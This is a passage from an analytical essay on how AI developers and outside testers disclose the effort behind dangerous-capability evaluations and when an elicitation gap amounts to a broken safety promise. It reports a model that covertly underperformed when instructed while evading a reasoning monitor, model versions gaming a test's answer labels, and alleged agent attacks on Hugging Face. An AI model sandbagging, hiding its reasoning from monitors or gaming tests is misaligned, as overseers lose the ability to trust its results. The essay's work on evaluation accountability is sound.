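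The hacking tests come with the most detail about scaffolds, tools and attempts. In one benchmark, OpenAI combined five attempts at each software flaw. In another, it reported results for one attempt and for the best of four, along with the tokens used. Its experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They used the company's standard coding scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). The experts supervised the runs but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and after 12 more it broke into the official release.

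These figures measure the model's running time, not staff time. OpenAI does report effort for its automated search for jailbreaks, one portion of which used about 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, equivalent to a thousand chips running for more than eight days. That compute was spent attacking the model's safeguards rather than drawing out its skills.

The tests of AI research skills deserve the closest reading because OpenAI claims that the model falls short on them. In one, Astra has to improve a small language model using a single chip. OpenAI disclosed that it used a reduced version of this test, which allows five hours instead of ten. A critic could reasonably ask for the ten-hour score, and ask whether Astra could also use 64 subagents in these tests.

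OpenAI reports several faults it found in its own tests. It repaired an automatic grader that misjudged some answers. It suspected that Astra achieved one perfect hacking score partly by remembering flaws from training. On September 22 it corrected Astra's results on a medical benchmark because of a configuration error in the test. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, both versions of Astra scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. When a new model does worse than its predecessor, that is a reason to examine the failed runs. OpenAI read the records and found that some intermediate versions had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software, but a leak like that would raise scores, so it doesn't explain the drop.

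Reading transcripts may also be less useful than it was. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it covertly underperformed. A developer's statement that it read the transcripts and saw no sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than about earlier models.

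OpenAI still says in its general introduction to the capability tests that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", which adds little on its own. The useful disclosures are in the descriptions of particular tests.

### Other developers' recent reports

In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives separate results for a helpful-only version and the finished model in a test of online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own, and the finished model refused. Because the results are separate, readers can see that refusals didn't cause the helpful-only version's low score.

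Anthropic described one part of its failure analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 in similar detail, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It took a random sample of 1,000 test records from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate errors and a lack of effort. The description covers only these failures, so an outsider couldn't learn from it how often a software fault had ended a run.

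Published details can also be wrong. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) stated that one test had a limit of a million tokens. Six days later it corrected this to no limit. Anyone who had copied the published limit in the meantime would unknowingly have run a much weaker test than Anthropic's.

Sometimes a developer discloses what it didn't test, which shows outsiders where to look for an elicitation gap. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company ran its evaluations with a single agent unless it stated otherwise, although customers can also use the model as a team of agents. Similarly, OpenAI explained in 2025 that it had not rerun its tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, which spends extra computation on parallel lines of reasoning, and had relied on the ordinary version's results as a close substitute.

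### Outside testers and their conditions

Outside testers should report the same nine facts, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that most academic papers don't include them. Testers whom a developer invites before a release should also report the conditions under which they worked.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that conditions for outside testers have been getting worse. Some testers said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Several groups often share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a thorough test. Money also limits testing. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, said a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would require undisclosed software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

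A usage cap can rule out the most informative tests. If four groups share a connection that handles 2 million tokens a minute, each group gets 500,000. At that rate, five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 2 million tokens per attempt, use a billion tokens and take about 33 hours. At 50 million tokens per attempt, where AISI's hacking scores were still rising, the same plan takes almost 35 days. A group with five days could finish only the smaller test, and its report would show a low score with no obvious sign that the cap was responsible.

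AISI described such limits when it examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI records in the system card that the institute had limited testing time, couldn't complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, and found up to 80% of the reasoning summaries missing from long simulated attacks. Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking skills, disclosed that the model had no public internet access. It also reported that Astra solved 9 of 10 long scenarios at least once and succeeded on 59% of attempts on average, so later scores can be compared with the matching figure.

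Invited testers may have reasons not to disclose poor testing conditions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with no uniform rules and potential conflicts of interest. Developers also often publish testers' results in their own reports or approve the testers' text before publication, as OpenAI did with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

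Groups that test a model after release don't depend on the developer's goodwill in this way, but they know less about what they are testing. They should at least record the date, the model name the service gave, and any jailbreak they used. They can also publish complete transcripts, which a developer can check against its own logs.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Some details could help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because their makers might not have fixed the flaws. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, although it showed them to selected outside experts. This risk is a good reason to withhold an exploit or a scenario, but not the number of attempts, the token limit or whether the model could refuse. Knowing that a company stopped after 12 attempts, for example, would help an attacker very little.

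Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some of the list. Competitors may want to copy a set of training examples or a scaffold that took a team months to build. A developer can still disclose that it used a private scaffold, when it started using it, and how many points the scaffold added compared with a public one. Staff time is commercially sensitive only if a competitor could learn something from it, which seems unlikely for a few hundred hours spent on a safety test.

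A developer can show an auditor details that have to stay secret. NPR reports that the companies that signed a White House document in September 2026 pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the company's earlier pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

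Access at that level would matter a great deal in an elicitation dispute, because an assessor could see which scaffolds the testers had available and whether anyone had proposed an easy improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the broader case, reporting that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work itself, but its account of late access matches what testers told Axios.

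An auditor could also settle arguments about which version of a model a developer tested. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each new model with an auditor, then wait a minimum number of days before using the model for anything except safety tests. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if the weights change. The suggested wait starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. It is meant to guarantee time for testing, but the filed hash would also prove which version the developer had tested, without revealing the weights.

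An auditor's private knowledge helps the public only if the auditor can publish a conclusion, including an unfavourable one. Outsiders would learn little from a bare statement that the testing was adequate. The auditor could instead confirm each of the nine facts and list which ones the developer asked to keep secret, and why.

### What silence shows

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a breach of its public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). By November, the Future of Life Institute could list scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts from Google's documents on the model. Google may have tested the model before release despite the missing report, but the later documents don't by themselves show that all the testing came before then.

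A developer's failure to mention a technique is stronger evidence that it wasn't used when developers usually report the techniques they use. Suppose half of all developers use a helpful-only model for a certain kind of test. If 90% of those who use one report it, a developer that doesn't mention one has about a 9% chance of having used it. If only 40% report it, the chance is about 38%. In 2025, five of eight large developers mentioned no elicitation techniques at all, so a developer's not mentioning a particular technique was poor evidence that it hadn't been used.

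An omission is more suspicious in an otherwise detailed report. If a developer gives the scaffold, tools and number of attempts for every hacking test, but leaves out the token limit for the one test that decides whether the model reaches a threshold, readers can reasonably suspect that the limit was low. They can be more confident if the developer declines a request for the figure and gives no good reason for withholding such a harmless number. Even then, the explanation may be an error in the report, as Anthropic's correction shows.

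Readers can refuse to give a developer credit for effort it doesn't describe, without assuming that it was careless. If an outside group publishes transcripts in which a model solves 55 tasks, the successes are real even if the group never says how long it worked. But unless it describes its effort, the group can't show that a realistic attacker or a diligent developer could have done the same.

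## Deciding whether a gap is a breach

A regulator, auditor or journalist judging an elicitation gap can work through seven questions in order. If the comparison is unfair, they can stop. Otherwise, which remaining questions matter depends on exactly what the developer promised.

| Question | Points to a breach | Points to extra effort, or to no case | Who should prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comparison fair? | Same model version, tasks and scoring, and the outsiders reproduced the developer's score first | Another version, looser scoring or one lucky run | Outsiders |
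| What exactly did the developer promise? | A step, result or method that the test lacked | Only an effort, or nothing on this kind of risk | Outsiders, from the version then in force |
| Was the extra method known and affordable before release? | Public, or already in the developer's hands, at a price a release test could bear | Invented later, or private to another company | Outsiders give its date and cost, and the developer explains why it couldn't use it |
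| Would the assumed attacker have had it? | Yes, with the skill, money and access the developer assumed | Only someone much stronger | Outsiders show what they needed, and the developer shows that its attacker lacked it |
| Did the safety margin cover it? | No margin, or one that nobody can explain | A reasoned margin that an unusual jump overran | Developer |
| Did the developer retest when it learned of the method? | Months went by without even a small trial | A prompt trial, and new safeguards if needed | Outsiders show when it knew, and the developer shows what it did |
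| Would the better result have changed the safeguards? | Yes, and the public went without them | No, though a promise may still be broken | Developer |

Some disputes can be settled without all seven. If a developer promised to fine-tune every model and did not fine-tune the model in dispute, the price of fine-tuning and the attacker's skill don't matter.

A gap's effect on safeguards usually determines how serious a breach is, not whether one occurred. An exception is a promise only to keep a model below a threshold, which the developer has kept as long as the model is actually below it.

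Developers have accepted that doubt about a model counts against them before a release. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that level out. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies had a similar rule. But this would be a poor rule for deciding whether a company broke a promise, since outsiders could establish a breach by publishing any score the company couldn't explain. It is fairer to divide the burden of proof much as product liability law does. Accusers would have to prove that the higher score is sound and that the promise covers it, and the developer would have to explain what only it can know.

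Outside results can also help show what a developer knew. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic (2024) committed to considering available outside evaluations of its models "or similar models" in its final assessment. If a university had published a much better score on the previous Claude model before Anthropic finished testing the next one, the company would have had difficulty claiming that it didn't know about the method.

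### Anthropic's shortfall of 2024

The nearest documented case is Anthropic's October 2024 admission that it had left best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting out of some tests, one of four shortfalls it listed. Anthropic wrote that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques" and that it believed "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". The company had disclosed the omissions in an internal report and had started to track such gaps systematically. It did not identify the evaluations, give their scores or mention rerunning them.

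There was no outside score to compare, but the other questions still apply. Anthropic conceded that the techniques were known when it called them basic. Chain-of-thought prompting takes a sentence in the prompt, and best-of-N only requires extra attempts, so any attacker with access to the model could have used both. There is therefore no reason to judge the company more leniently than it judged itself.

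The margin is harder to assess. Anthropic's old policy called for a sixfold buffer, but another of the company's four admissions was that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not give a confident figure. Davidson and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a ninefold increase in training computation on many tests. If that had held for Anthropic's tests, leaving out the prompt for such reasoning would have used up more than the whole buffer. It may well not have held, since the estimate came from older models, and a model that already reasons in its answers loses less without the prompt. But Anthropic published no argument for its belief that the risk was low.

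One critic of the new policy said publicly that they did not believe that statement, because it was hard to reconcile with the admission beside it and with the company's previous evaluation report. The critic still thought better elicitation would probably not have taken any of the models over a threshold. An Anthropic employee who had helped implement the policy replied with a more precise version of the statement, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across.

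Anthropic's published sentence is about the size of the gap, while the employee's is about its consequences. An outsider who got much higher scores from the same models would have refuted the published sentence but not the employee's. The employee's version is more believable and makes the published one misleading as written, yet Anthropic's page still had the original wording in May 2026.

The critic and the employee agreed on the point that matters most for safety, so the omission probably did no harm, but nobody outside Anthropic could confirm this without the scores. In the same discussion, another Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could audit the company's compliance at the time. A METR employee replied that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity.

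Anthropic committed a different sort of breach when it finished evaluations three days late. Its teams were still refining their elicitation, and the company thought the extra work improved the results. Testing badly to meet the deadline would have defeated the purpose of the schedule. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. The missing techniques clearly show a need for better tracking, but they don't show a need for flexibility, because no rigid rule had stopped anyone from asking a model to reason step by step.

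A company that discovers such a lapse today may not have to publish it. Under its current policy, Anthropic investigates staff reports of noncompliance and updates its board on them every quarter. If it confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it says only that it "may" tell the public.

### Allegations since 2025

Since 2025, nobody appears to have filed a complaint, published an audit or issued a regulatory finding whose main charge is that a developer did too little to elicit a model's capabilities, though several disputes come close.

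The most direct allegation came from a Financial Times report, summarised by the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, using specially collected data, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to the report, it had done this only with older, less capable models, at a time when its newer ones included o1 and o3-mini. If the report is right and the commitment covered the newer models, OpenAI skipped a specific step it had promised, which would be a breach even if no outside tester had obtained a higher score. Nobody with access to the company's records seems to have published a conclusion either way.

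METR's review of OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss comes closest to an audit. METR (2025) worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of earlier runs on o4-mini, and made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, and OpenAI carried out five of these, including all four that METR considered urgent. It added training data closer to a test on finding errors in laboratory protocols, plotted how scores rose with the inference budget, reported how the model performed when trained only not to refuse, and stated its assumptions about the attacker.

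The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make in 14 business days with data it could get. OpenAI did not ask METR whether someone with more resources than its assumed attacker could have made the model more dangerous. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and removed one reference from its text at OpenAI's request, though it reports that its conclusions stayed the same.

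METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI answered that it decided holistically. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not share them. An outsider who got a better biology score from gpt-oss therefore couldn't show that the score would have changed OpenAI's decision. Only OpenAI could answer that, so the burden of proof should fall on the developer. OpenAI has since published warning levels for some of GPT-6 Astra's biology tests.

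The lawsuits of November 2026 concern safeguards and loss of control rather than elicitation. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and monitoring and of ignoring its own policies before its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. This is almost the reverse of an elicitation complaint, in which the developer doesn't know its models are dangerous because it elicited too little. Several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that same month, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also centres on companies' loss of control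 over their agents.

Both suits could still matter to elicitation because they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a developer announced that a model lacked a skill while knowing that its tests were broken, the state could try the same argument about misleading statements. No court has yet ruled on that argument. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

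### Broken promises and badly written ones

Two earlier disputes about OpenAI depended on the wording of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework seemed to require for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI rejected that reading but called its own wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It had tried to clarify the rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, where it also applied the rule to that model.

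In its defence, OpenAI argued that the extra protections were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. If an outsider had elicited that autonomy from the model, it would have undermined the defence, and the elicitation gap could have become evidence in a case under SB 53.

The second dispute followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, but several experts argued that the models involved had reached Critical, the level above. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this. One of the two models was an unreleased system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the comparison with GPT-5.6's rating uncertain. Tyler Johnson, the founder of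 the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold favoured the critics. But the definition mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and he wasn't sure that the flaws used in the attack qualified.

A promise is badly written if people who agree on all the facts can still reasonably disagree about whether the developer kept it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model crossed one threshold if it succeeded at half the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix described those tasks as placeholders. Anthropic later changed the tasks without changing the policy, and admitted that one could read the old text as forbidding this. The critic who doubted Anthropic's statement on elicitation had also accused the company of downgrading the threshold to a warning line, but withdrew the charge after rereading the text.

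In such a case, critics can fairly blame the company for unclear drafting but not for a breach. The company shouldn't get credit for a commitment that it could satisfy under either reading. It can fix the problem by publishing clearer wording before it tests the next model.

In an honest error, unlike in both of these cases, the developer understood its promise and did what the promise required, but reached the wrong answer. Good records are the best evidence of an honest error because they show what the testers believed before the higher score appeared.

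### Four invented cases

A developer promises that its evaluations will match what a criminal with ordinary programming skills and $5,000 could get from its models. In March its new model solves 31 of 100 hacking tasks, against a threshold of 50. In April a university group tests the same model. It first reruns the developer's set-up and gets 32. Then, in a weekend and for $600, it gets 54 using a scaffold that had been public since November but that the developer had not used. The group later solves 52 of 100 new tasks.

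This gap is a breach because the comparison is fair, the scaffold was public and cheap, and the assumed criminal could have used it. The developer's 19-point margin doesn't excuse the gap, since it was meant to cover later advances. The gap is a breach even if the testers had never heard of the scaffold, because they had promised to match an attacker who could have found it.

The verdict would be less harsh if the developer produced a record from February showing that its testers had tried the scaffold on ten tasks and seen no improvement. With true success rates of 31% without the scaffold and 54% with it, a trial that small could show no improvement by chance up to about one time in five. The developer would then have made an honest error in concluding that the scaffold didn't help, though its trial was too small for a model it meant to release with ordinary safeguards.

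**A method invented after release.** Another developer promises state-of-the-art elicitation. In January it tries every strong public scaffold, checks that a larger inference budget no longer raises its score, and reports a score of 28, which is 22 points below the threshold of 50. It bases that margin on three older models, none of which improved by more than 15 points in six months. In May a security company invents a new kind of scaffold, and in June it reports a score of 57.

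The developer did not break a promise with its January test. Its margin proved too small, but it had a reason for choosing that margin and had never seen a jump of 29 points. Whether the gap is a breach depends on how the developer responds. Suppose the security company sends its transcripts on June 10, and within a week the developer runs the scaffold on 20 tasks and solves 11. If it adds the stronger safeguards by early July, it has done everything that could reasonably be expected.

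If the developer waits until November, whether it is in breach depends on what it promised about existing models. A signatory to the EU Code would probably have failed to update its report within a reasonable time. A developer that promised only to test before release has broken no written commitment, and the fault is that its commitment doesn't cover models after release.

**Fine-tuning of a closed model.** A third developer keeps its weights private and sells no fine-tuning service. It tests the model with refusals removed, then after training on five good examples, and reports a score of 26. It later gives special access to a university laboratory, which spends $200,000 training the model on 3,000 worked exercises. The model then scores 61. An older model that plainly lacked the skill gains almost as much from the same training.

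On these facts, the laboratory's result reflects extra effort and does not show a breach. The training probably taught the model the skill, and no customer could have done that training. The developer should still have to show why it considers theft of the weights unlikely, because $200,000 would be a small sum for a group able to steal a leading model.

The verdict would change if the laboratory had needed only ten examples to reach 58, since the developer would have to explain why its own short training did not bring out the skill. It would also change if the developer had opened a fine-tuning service without testing fine-tuned copies.

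A developer promises to raise the inference budget in every hacking test until the score levels off, but it forgets to do so for one model and reports a score of 12. Outsiders remove the budget limit, change nothing else, and get 34. Both scores are below the threshold of 50.

The developer broke its promise, although a correct test would have led to the same safeguards. It should publish a correction and reassess its margin, which is 16 points, not 38. If someone at the company had noticed the limit before publication and left the 12 uncorrected, the developer would have knowingly published a misleading result, which is worse than breaking a testing rule.

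Even a harmless gap can cause trouble later, because developers often clear a new model by comparing it with an older one. Suppose the next model scores 27 with the same forgotten limit, so the developer thinks it is 23 points below the threshold. If the limit lowers the score by 22 points, the real score is 49, and an outsider with a slightly better prompt could take it over the threshold.
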